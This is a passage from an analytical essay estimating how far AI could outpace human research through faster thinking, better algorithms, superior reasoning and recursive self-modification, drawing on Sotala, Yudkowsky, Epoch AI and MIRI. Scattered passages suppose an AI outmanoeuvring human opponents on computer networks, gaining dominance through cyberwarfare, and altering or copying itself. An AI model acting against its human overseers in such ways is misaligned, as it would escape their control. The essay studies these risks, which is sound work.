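| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Researchers | None better than today's median | The usual mixture | All world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if losing so much time and talent would slow progress that much, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by about the same factor. AutomatedCorp should then improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

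Speed may account for little of this gain. They assume that λ is about 0.3 when a company grows from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers, so the extra staff alone would make research 3.2 times as fast. If the advantages multiply, speed and better researchers together account for the remaining factor of about six. The same calculation for the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp gives a factor of about three. On these guesses, making researchers 50 times as fast would speed up AI research by three to six times, or less if some of that gain comes from their higher quality.

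The figure of 50 includes a factor of three because AIs can work around the clock, and some allowance for better coordination and for handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models. The thinking itself would therefore be at most about 17 times as fast.

The comparison works only if gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, and Greenblatt and Lifland give several reasons they might not be. A week is hardly long enough for people to start a project, so SlowCorp may lose more from having less time than AutomatedCorp gains from having more. A company may also have balanced its spending on staff and computers, so that losing staff would hurt more than adding staff would help, just as a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat but one with a hundred times as much gains very little.

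Their main reply is to imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people and no better at research than an average human specialist. To the aliens, a company like NormalCorp would seem astonishingly fast. They could argue that more speed would be useless to them, and they would be wrong. We should not be confident in the same argument about ourselves unless we have some reason to think that the benefits of speed run out at the human level.

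This is a fair reason not to assume that human researchers work at the ideal speed, but it cannot establish a number, because the estimate still depends on an intuition about a company that has never existed. SlowCorp might also do better than we expect, because a civilisation that had always been short of working hours would have developed research methods that relied on computers instead.

### Experiments take as long as before

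AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast, but their computers don't run any faster. A training run that takes a month would feel to them like more than four years. They also spread their computing over many more hours of work, which leaves one H100-year for each researcher-year, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this would hold them back severely. The computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, and it remained useful throughout. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, replied that the limit may be the number of experiments near the largest feasible size, and that this number did not grow in the same way. If researchers had received all that computing power but had never been allowed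 to run anything larger than AlexNet, it would probably have stopped helping. We therefore can't infer how much AutomatedCorp would achieve from the history of computing power.

Other sciences depend on slower equipment. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* notes that much research may need technical equipment and laboratories as well as researchers. Amdahl's law applies here too. Just as adding workers speeds up only the work that can be shared, making a researcher think faster speeds up only the part of a project that consists of thinking.

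| Share of the project that is thinking | Researcher 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 34 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 50 times | 1,000 times |

Yudkowsky places mathematics at one end of this range, because it is limited by little except the mathematician's thinking. High-energy physics and parts of astronomy are near the other end. He writes that doubling every astronomer's speed might only make them more frustrated by the shortage of telescope time.

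He argues that most fields are closer to mathematics than this suggests. Laboratories commonly close at night so that researchers can sleep, but nobody would leave a particle accelerator or a major telescope idle. If equipment were the main limit elsewhere, other laboratories would run theirs all night too. This is good evidence that researchers' time is scarce today, but weaker evidence about researchers who work 50 times as fast. Equipment that is idle for 16 hours a day could do three times as much work if it ran continuously, and after that it would be the limit. Some experiments, such as growing cells, also continue while the laboratory is closed.

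Faster researchers could respond by building better instruments, which would be worth much more once instruments had become the bottleneck. Yudkowsky grants that construction takes time and that this might prevent a very rapid takeoff. Researchers could also think harder before each experiment and extract more from existing data. Yudkowsky suggests that if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) might follow very soon.

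DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict most protein structures well, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky. But it learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining in laboratories, and researchers still have to make and test the proteins they design. Faster thinking can speed up the analysis of existing measurements, but the rate of new measurements still depends on laboratory equipment.

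### How far speed alone could take an AI

A single AI with the abilities of one good scientist and 50 times the speed would have 50 years to study and work in each calendar year, enough to learn several professions from books. In mathematics, it would do 50 times as much as one person. A laboratory of 1,000 scientists does about 32 times as much as one person if λ is 0.5, and four times as much if λ is 0.2, so the AI outpaces the laboratory at either value. Ten million researchers do about 3,200 times as much as one person if λ is 0.5, far more than the AI, but only 25 times as much if λ is 0.2. That last result probably reflects the formula's limits more than the AI's abilities, because the formula treats ten million people with different knowledge as if they were 25 copies of the same scientist.

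In a field where experiments take up a fifth of the time, the same AI does only 4.6 times as much as one person. It would do roughly as much as the laboratory at the lower value of λ and far less at the higher one. Even at infinite speed, it would do at most five times as much as one person unless it found a way to need fewer experiments.

Speed gives an AI the clearest advantage where events move as fast as it does, as on computer networks. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the Slammer worm, which infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed. Neither involved much intelligence, but people had little time to react. An AI that thought 50 times as fast as its human opponents would have more than eight hours of thought in those ten minutes, and could change its plan many times before they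 agreed on a response. If its plan required a new vaccine or factory, its opponents would have months to respond.

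## Better algorithms: more capability from the same hardware

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem, and a better one reaches the same result with less computation. A program that sorts 1,000 names by comparing every name with every other makes about 500,000 comparisons. A program that sorts small groups and then merges them makes about 10,000, so it finishes about 50 times as fast on the same computer. With a million names, it is about 25,000 times as fast.

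Savings like this act as extra hardware. If somebody finds a way to run a mind with a tenth of the computation, chips that could run 400 million minds can run 4 billion. Their owner might prefer to run the same number of minds faster, or to train a more capable model on the same machines. Researchers often combine hardware and software in one quantity:

effective computing power = physical computing power × gain in efficiency

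The gain has the same effect whether people or AIs discover it.

### A planning problem solved 43 million times as fast

Sotala's main example comes from PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the council of scientists and engineers that advises the US president. The example concerns linear programming, a mathematical technique for finding, say, the cheapest way for a factory to meet its orders with limited materials and staff. According to Martin Grötschel, an expert on such problems, one production plan would have taken 82 years to work out with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times as fast. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

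Over 15 years, the algorithms became on average twice as fast each year, and the processors 1.6 times as fast each year. Sotala also cites a 30,000-fold gain from algorithms between 1991 and 2008 in mixed integer programming, a harder type of problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

These cases show that a computer may achieve only a tiny fraction of what it could because nobody has found a good method. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, for two reasons. A planning problem has a best answer that a program can prove is the best, so the software of 2003 could find that answer sooner but could not improve on it. Mathematicians also knew exactly what the software had to do, and nobody can specify general intelligence that precisely.

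The planning problem, which PCAST offered as just one example, is also an unusually favourable case. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms in other fields. On problems with a million items, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, but many others had stagnated.

Progress later slowed even in linear programming. Between about 2001 and 2020, its algorithms became only nine times as fast, a gain of 12% a year, while those for mixed integer programming became 50 times as fast. These averages understate the progress because newer programs can solve many problems that were once impractical to solve. In one recent collection, 62% of the problems had once taken more than 24 hours and now take 104 seconds on average. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of about 20 in that speedup.

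In 2013, Katja Grace compared gains from algorithms with gains from hardware in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that in many of these areas, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown repeat her warning that such figures are probably optimistic, because people notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

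### How fast language models improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in language models by choosing a level of performance and estimating how much less computation developers need each year to train a model that reaches it. They do this because a language model has no single correct output that a better algorithm could reach sooner. Their three main methods have given very different results.

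Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and training:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and the other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, they treated each model as if it had more parameters and more text than it really had, by a factor that grows at a constant rate. They then found the rate that best fitted about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is almost a threefold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall each year.

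This estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length. It also assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on the estimate calls this assumption clearly false and reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be substantially faster or slower, perhaps as much as nine times slower.

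Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance on practical tests instead. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the computation used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms. The constant k measures how much capability rises with more computation. To estimate it, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of each family differ in size but share the same training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

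exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold fall each year, while using Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. If k is low, extra computation explains little of the improvement in AI, so the equation attributes more of it to algorithms. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

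The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI set a series of thresholds on an index of ten tests. For each threshold, it drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The slope shows how quickly the training computation needed to reach that threshold fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds MIRI considered most reliable was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

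The slopes ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and one critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The data published with *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on the forum LessWrong show one cause. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the thresholds, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less computation. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week, so Grok 3 had probably used more computation than it needed. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama model reduced the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic's forecast for the following year was a 13-fold fall, not far from MIRI's 20-fold.

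| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of leading models | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | About 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind, because developers already know that the goal is achievable and can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and needed about 3% of the computation, but the larger model had to exist first. Fast catching up would let many developers build an AGI soon after the first one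 appeared, but whether AI outpaces people depends more on progress at the frontier, where developers have no existing model to copy.

Training with less computation also doesn't always mean that the same chips can run more AIs. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a model released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth as much training computation. But it reasons at length before answering, and it costs more to use than the older one. MIRI cites separate work, accounting for the number of tokens a model writes, in which the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Algorithms accounted for a factor of about three.

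### Gains that appear only at large scale

Almost six years passed between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. At tenfold a year, algorithms would have improved about a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests two explanations. Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better data, because developers now train models on carefully filtered text, much of it written by other models. Some methods may also save much more computation in large models than in small ones.

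*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the second explanation. The rate estimated in 2024 implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a gain of 21.7 times over a 2012-style model, but the combined gain was only 7.9 times because the improvements overlapped. Even after adding estimates from other research for methods they could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times.

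They then trained both designs at several sizes. The older design, an LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The newer one, the Transformer, was introduced in 2017 and relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, just as the better sorting method saves more work on a longer list.

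Extended to the largest models of 2023, these trends give a total gain of 3,360 times:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training text contributes 3.7.
- All the other improvements together contribute about 2.6.

Only the last group works equally well at every scale. The first two account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically so that each doubling counts equally.

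The evidence for these large factors is indirect. The biggest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, and applying the trend to 2023 models means extending it to about 100,000 times as much computation. Transformers have also had years of tuning that LSTMs never received at large scale, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently rose in a year when training computation grew little. Better data explains that rise more easily than methods that depend on scale.

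If Gundlach and colleagues are right, past rates of progress are a poor guide to what would happen if hardware stopped growing. They imagine developers who invent nothing new and train the same kind of Transformer with more computation every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, because each larger model benefits more from a method that already existed. But its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so by that measure the growth rate is zero.

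The gains are still real. Somebody who owned a 2023-sized computer in 2012 would have gained the full factor of 3,360 from better algorithms on the same machine, or about 2.1-fold a year. With a very small computer, the gain would have been a factor of less than 100, or at most 1.5-fold a year. The gain from better algorithms on fixed hardware therefore depends on how much hardware there is, and today's AI developers have a great deal.

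Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case. The usual model of AI progress is

C = A × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. On this model, doubling A always doubles C. In their alternative, better algorithms help only as long as T is greater than A. Beyond that point a brilliant new method adds nothing until somebody builds more computers.

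A shortage of hardware could also prevent researchers from recognising a good idea, because a method that helps only at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate.

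### Many small steps and a few large ones

In the fields Grace studied, improvements tended to be small and progress was fairly smooth. Progress in language models has been less even. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the progress they measured, again on a logarithmic scale, and developers made only modest refinements before and after it. Estimates of how much the Transformer reduced the compute needed at 2017 scale range from 20-fold to 77-fold. On this evidence, software for language models made one jump of more than tenfold in 11 years.

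Reasoning models, which developers began to sell in 2024, are arguably another such advance. They work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that their early advantage on science and mathematics tests was roughly equivalent to using ten times as much training computation, though they cost more to run.

Even this change did not produce an obvious leap. Ho and colleagues found in their 2025 study that a forecast made in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They also found that the capability of leading models had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. But this acceleration began several months before reasoning models appeared, and the method used to detect it produced false positives 38% of the time on average in simulations with no real acceleration.

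To be sudden, a breakthrough must deliver much more than a year of ordinary progress at once. A tenfold gain is worth 2.1 years of progress if efficiency normally triples each year, but only one year if it normally grows tenfold. A hundredfold gain is worth between two and 4.2 years. The 2025 scale gives a more concrete comparison. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, a gap that took OpenAI 29 months to cross with the help of more hardware. Crossing it in one step on the same hardware would take a gain of

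exp(1.05 / 0.168) ≈ 520 times,

or between about 190 and 6,300 times with the values of k from the different Llama families. That is at least twice what the Transformer saved when it was introduced, and probably much more. A breakthrough this large is possible, and Byrnes expects one that would create a hardware overhang, but nothing comparable has happened so far in language models.

Developers also have to train a new model, which can take months, before they benefit from a better training method. Improvements in how a finished model runs don't require retraining, so they can spread faster.

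### More from a fixed number of chips

Suppose chip production stopped, but better algorithms continued to cut the computation needed to run an AI to a third each year. After three years, chips that could run 400 million minds at the start could run 10.8 billion. The extra minds would still have to divide up the work, so research would go only 5.2 times as fast at λ = 0.5 and 1.9 times as fast at λ = 0.2.

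Owners could instead use better algorithms to make each AI more capable. With no increase in training computation, this would add about 0.3 units of capability a year on the 2025 scale (plausibly 0.1 to 0.5), just over half of the 0.55 units that leading models gain each year. Without new hardware, progress would slow but probably not stop. Capability rises with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same 0.39 units, and exponential growth in efficiency produces only linear growth in capability.

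It is hard to say when such growth would take an AI past a laboratory or past humanity, because the scale is based on test questions and has no point that represents the ability of either. Nobody knows how far the growth could go, either. Sorting has a known limit, because any method that works by comparing names needs roughly as many comparisons as the merging program makes. Decades of further research could hardly improve on that program. Nobody knows of such a limit for general intelligence, and Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it would be to improve a general AI's algorithms.

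The brain gives a rough idea of how much further algorithms could improve. If a person's brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, it performs about 10²³ in 30 years, and training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as many. Algorithms improving sixfold each year would close that gap in just under five years. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, Grok 4 took only five times as many, and the gap would close in less than a year. The comparison ignores whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, and Grok 4 cannot do everything a 30-year-old can. But the brain may not be the most efficient design possible, since evolution had to build it from living cells, so algorithms might keep improving after matching it.

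## Thinking better than people: bias, expertise and the limits of prediction

An AI with better algorithms might avoid mistakes that people would make however long they thought. How much this would help depends on how far human thinking falls short of the best possible. If people already predict the world nearly as well as anything could, even an AI that reasoned perfectly would gain little.

### Human handicaps

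In his 2010 paper, Sotala listed only one human handicap, the difficulty of understanding minds unlike our own. He treated errors in reasoning as something an AI could remove by improving itself. His 2012 survey grouped the two together and added beliefs that people hold for social reasons.

Many errors come from mental shortcuts. If someone asks how much a company will grow in the next five years, people tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. This often works, but it ignores whatever might stop the growth. People can consider such obstacles, but doing so takes deliberate effort. Sotala suggests that a digital mind could edit the shortcut or check the quick answer before accepting it.

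More computing power might remove some biases. More intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one had expected it. Sotala takes this as a sign that limited mental capacity causes at least some errors. But some shortcuts are useful, and an AI might do well to keep them. Gigerenzer and Brighton, whom he cites, argue that simple rules can predict better than elaborate ones when data are scarce, because an elaborate rule also fits the chance features of the few known cases.

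Social motives cause other errors. People may overestimate their chances of success because confidence attracts allies, or react emotionally to an idea and then look for respectable reasons to justify their reaction. Sotala thinks a mind without these habits could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories. Its advantage over science as a whole would be smaller, because scientists criticise one another's work partly to catch such errors.

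An AI would not automatically be free of bias, and Sotala acknowledged in 2010 that the first AIs might have worse limitations than people. Language models learn from human writing, which contains human mistakes. Developers then train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement with the user over accuracy.

### Misreading other minds

People understand one another using mental faculties that evolved for dealing with humans and overlap with those they use to think about themselves. These faculties fail even across small differences in mental state. For example, calm people overestimate how well they will control themselves when angry or afraid. People also tend to imagine non-human minds as human, even when an experimenter tells them not to.

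Sotala expected humans and digital minds to have trouble understanding each other at first. An AGI might start without a good model of human behaviour, and uploads that had edited their own minds might no longer understand people who hadn't. Both sides would learn, but a digital mind could build a special module for modelling people. It might also change too fast for people to keep up.

Language models have largely skipped the mutual stage because they learn from an enormous record of what people write to one another, while people have only a few years' experience of language models. But people can put the same question to a model thousands of times, change one detail and compare the answers, which no AI can do to a person. Sotala didn't discuss this advantage.

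### How experts know what to do

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) examines how far AI could surpass people and how easily. It treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions best serve a goal. AI research had no precise theory of how a mind acquires such abilities, so Sotala turned to studies of human experts.

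He relies mainly on the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that carefully comparing all the options is typical of novices. Experts usually recognise a situation as one of a familiar type. From this they know what to aim for, which details matter, what should happen next and how people normally respond.

Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed almost immediately. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but he had noticed that the fire did not match the pattern he had learned.

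In unfamiliar situations, experts mentally simulate how things reached this point and what each action would lead to. Klein found that these simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps. Even such simple simulations can be useful. One professor predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. His main mistake was to believe the government's promise to close unproductive factories ruthlessly.

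Sotala assumes that an AI's expertise would have the same two parts, pattern recognition and simulation. He claims only that a machine might surpass people with roughly human-like methods if it could apply them on a larger scale, not that an AI must think like a person.

### What the superforecasters show

Sotala's main evidence about simulation comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events. For example, they had to say whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The organisers called the best of them "superforecasters" and measured accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives probability p to the outcome that happens, the score on a yes-or-no question is

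2 × (1 − p)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, equivalent to always assigning the correct outcome a probability of about 65% and 57% respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to 81%. Some of that improvement may reflect easier questions, so the first-year comparison between the two groups is more reliable.

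Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. They had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, and at least some spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. Sotala infers that they did not consider vastly more factors than the others, so a modest improvement in thinking can let people predict considerably further ahead. This is good evidence that most people predict much less accurately than is possible, but it doesn't show how accurate predictions could become.

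A more famous claim is less well supported: that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had secret information. It comes from a newspaper columnist, whose source in the project put the difference at about 30%. The intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

One superforecaster, Bill Flack, had to predict whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first studied whether polonium could still be detectable after several years. Then he listed the ways it might have got there and researched what each would require. Israel or a Palestinian enemy could have poisoned Arafat, or somebody could have contaminated the body later to frame Israel.

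An AI could investigate all these possibilities at once and combine the results. Forecasters who worked in teams gained something from dividing up the work, scoring 0.05 to 0.10 better than comparable individuals in the first year. They still had to read much of the same material and write to one another, which an AI might avoid. But its lines of thought would probably share blind spots, as copies of one model do.

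To forecast better than people, an AI would also need more than extra memory chips. Sotala points out that human working memory may depend on how well a person separates relevant from irrelevant information, which is closer to a software problem. An AI that could hold 10,000 facts in mind but couldn't tell which ones mattered might forecast no better than a person.

### Patterns that people miss

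Simulations need accurate patterns, and computers can find some that people would not think to look for. Even in the 2010s, a program that knew only which Facebook pages people had "liked" could describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. Sotala concludes that how predictable something is depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory.

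He also considers how quickly a mind can learn. Child prodigies reach a professional standard with far less practice than adults, apparently helped by exceptional working memory and attention to detail. A long-term American study of very able children suggests that the benefits of intelligence continue to the top of the human range. About 1% of the general population had earned patents. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter had done so, as had 19% of a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level.

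These figures do not measure how valuable the patents were, and very able children may also receive better teaching. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that extra intelligence stops helping just above average.

The study covers only minds within the human range, so Sotala adds an argument from biology. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals limit human intelligence. It would be a coincidence if thinking better stopped being useful at exactly the level these limits allow. He also cites Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability do not always need exponentially more hardware. Vinding would reply that much of the human advantage comes from language and accumulated knowledge, which a comparison of brain sizes leaves out.

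### Where prediction stops

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, one of Sotala's opponents, argues that small errors in a forecast grow the further ahead it extends, until uncertainty overwhelms it. He says that reducing the uncertainty takes exponentially more computation, which limits how intelligent anything can usefully be. An early draft that Sotala (2016) posted under the same title covers Lawrence's argument at greater length.

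In a chaotic system such as the weather, errors grow roughly exponentially at first. If an error starts at size e, doubles every d days and makes the forecast useless at size E, the forecast lasts

T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

Suppose that errors double every two days and that the initial error is 1% of the size that makes a forecast useless. The forecast then stays useful for about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate extend that to 20 days, and measurements a hundred times as accurate to about 27. Each tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days. A better mind could make fuller use of the existing measurements, but past a certain point it would need more instruments to forecast further ahead.

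Recent weather models that learn from decades of past weather now outperform traditional physical models on many measures, up to about two weeks ahead. This shows that people had not reached the limit of weather prediction, but the new models still cannot forecast a particular day's weather months in advance.

Feedback matters too, because a mind can't correct a mistake it never discovers. The psychologist James Shanteau compared the kinds of experts who perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, with those who perform badly, including stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts. A weather forecaster faces much the same task every day and soon learns the result, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a new problem each time and may never find out who was right.

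Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on bias, and Klein, who had emphasised experts' skill, agreed in 2009 on when people can trust expert intuition. The subject must have stable patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice with rapid, clear feedback. The table applies these conditions to several subjects.

| Subject | Feedback | What better thinking could add |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software security | Often quick and clear | A great deal, with few outside experiments |
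| Weather | Daily | Somewhat longer forecasts, limited by measurements |
| Poker and warfare | Clear in poker, rare and costly in war | Better results on average, but no certain victory |
| Politics up to a year ahead | Clear but slow | Substantial gains, judging by the superforecasters |
| Politics three to five years ahead | Very slow | Probably little, since even good forecasts approach chance |
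| What would have happened without Hitler, Stalin and Mao | None | Nobody could tell |

Sotala suggested in 2017 that a program with enough worked proofs to learn from might develop superhuman mathematical intuition. Theorem provers at the time could identify valid steps but not which ones were worth taking. By July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which was enough for a gold medal.

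Skilled forecasters can predict some consequences of rare events that nobody foresees. Superforecasters have shown no ability to predict events like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once such an attack has happened, they can predict fairly well whether the United States will threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban will give in.

### Experiments and the domains that matter

Some critics think a lack of experience would hold an AI back more than any limit on prediction. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that recorded material can also provide feedback. Chess players improve by studying old games, guessing each move a grandmaster made and then checking the answer. An AI could do the same with millions of recorded conversations, predicting each reply before reading it.

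This works less well when the AI itself becomes part of the situation. A reader of *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 forum essay, doubted that an agent would find data about a world without it as useful as data from its own actions. For example, a recording of someone talking to a friend doesn't show how they would respond to an AI trying to get their password.

The essay argues that simulations could not replace most experiments, because they would take far too much computation, and that an AI would also need factories, energy and legal permits. Sotala accepts that physics would probably need new experiments, but he replies that an AI could concentrate on the subjects that are easiest to master, such as programming, mathematics and software security, and might gain enough capability from them.

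How good this answer is depends on the threshold. Excellence in a few subjects may be enough for a crucial capability such as cyberwarfare, but it is not enough to outpace a pharmaceutical laboratory, whose results depend on biology. Sotala also notes that by the time anyone builds an AGI, its human opponents will have sophisticated narrow AI, some of which could detect an AGI and respond to it. He leaves open what effect this would have.

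Sotala's conclusion became more cautious as he revised the paper. In the summary of the 2016 draft, he wrote that the limits of prediction hardly constrain AI in practice, and that AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks. In the revised summary, he drops both claims and concludes that AI could still "substantially improve on human intelligence". He expects something closer to a strong chess player than to the fictional mastermind whose plan covers every possibility. A strong player can't work out the whole game in advance but responds to each new position better than a novice does.

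### What one better mind could do

A single AI that thought at human speed but better than anyone would easily outpace one ordinary expert in any subject where people make avoidable mistakes. To match a laboratory of 1,000 scientists, it would have to do four to 32 times as much research as one of them, for λ between 0.2 and 0.5. In the American study, the most able group was five times as likely to have earned patents as the lowest quarter of the top 1%, so a factor of four is not obviously out of reach, although earning a patent is a crude measure of research. The studies of human experts give no reason to expect a factor of 32 across science as a whole.

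When experiments are slow, better thinking has an advantage over faster thinking because it can reduce the number of experiments needed. If chemists would normally test 1,000 compounds to find one that works, an AI that correctly narrows the candidates to ten would cut the testing by 99%. The AI would need enough earlier data to make that prediction. For a new disease that nobody has studied, even a brilliant AI would still have many compounds to test.

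A better mind might also have an idea that would never occur to any number of ordinary ones. In mathematics, where others can check the proof, one such idea could put that mind ahead of everyone who had worked on a problem.

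## Self-modification: AI that improves AI

When an AI discovers a better algorithm for itself, the improvement may also make it better at finding the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement. In an example from Sotala, an AGI gets better at recognising patterns, which lets it notice inefficiencies in its own program. Correcting them frees processing time, which it uses to find others. People have long done something similar by inventing tools and forms of organisation that help them invent more, but the basic design of the brain has stayed the same.

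### What a digital mind could change

In Sotala's simplest case, an AGI reads about a faster version of a method it already uses and installs it. An upload could alter its emulated neurons to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic engineering.

New modules could give a mind abilities that people lack. Sotala discusses Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would do for computer code what the visual cortex does for sight. The visual cortex lets people see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. A codic cortex might let a mind see just as easily that two differently written programs do the same thing, which a human programmer has to work out step by step. A module for designing other modules would be especially valuable, because improving it would improve all the modules it later designed.

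Changes to motivation are more dangerous. An upload worried about its friends dying might give itself the delusion that they will always be alive. It would then feel better and might see no reason to undo the change. This is wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. Smaller changes can also do damage. A mind that removed its capacity for boredom might spend years on a problem it should have abandoned.

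A mind could try to prove mathematically that a change to itself would leave its goals intact. It could also experiment on copies of itself. Sotala imagines a mind making thousands or even millions of copies, each with a different modification, testing them over a long period, and deleting those that had become worse or no better.

Suppose one change in 1,000 improves a mind by 1%, and each test takes a week. A mind with room to test 1,000 copies at once would improve by about 1% a week and double its performance in 16 months. If it could test only one copy at a time, the same gain would take more than 1,300 years. This method of self-modification therefore depends heavily on copying.

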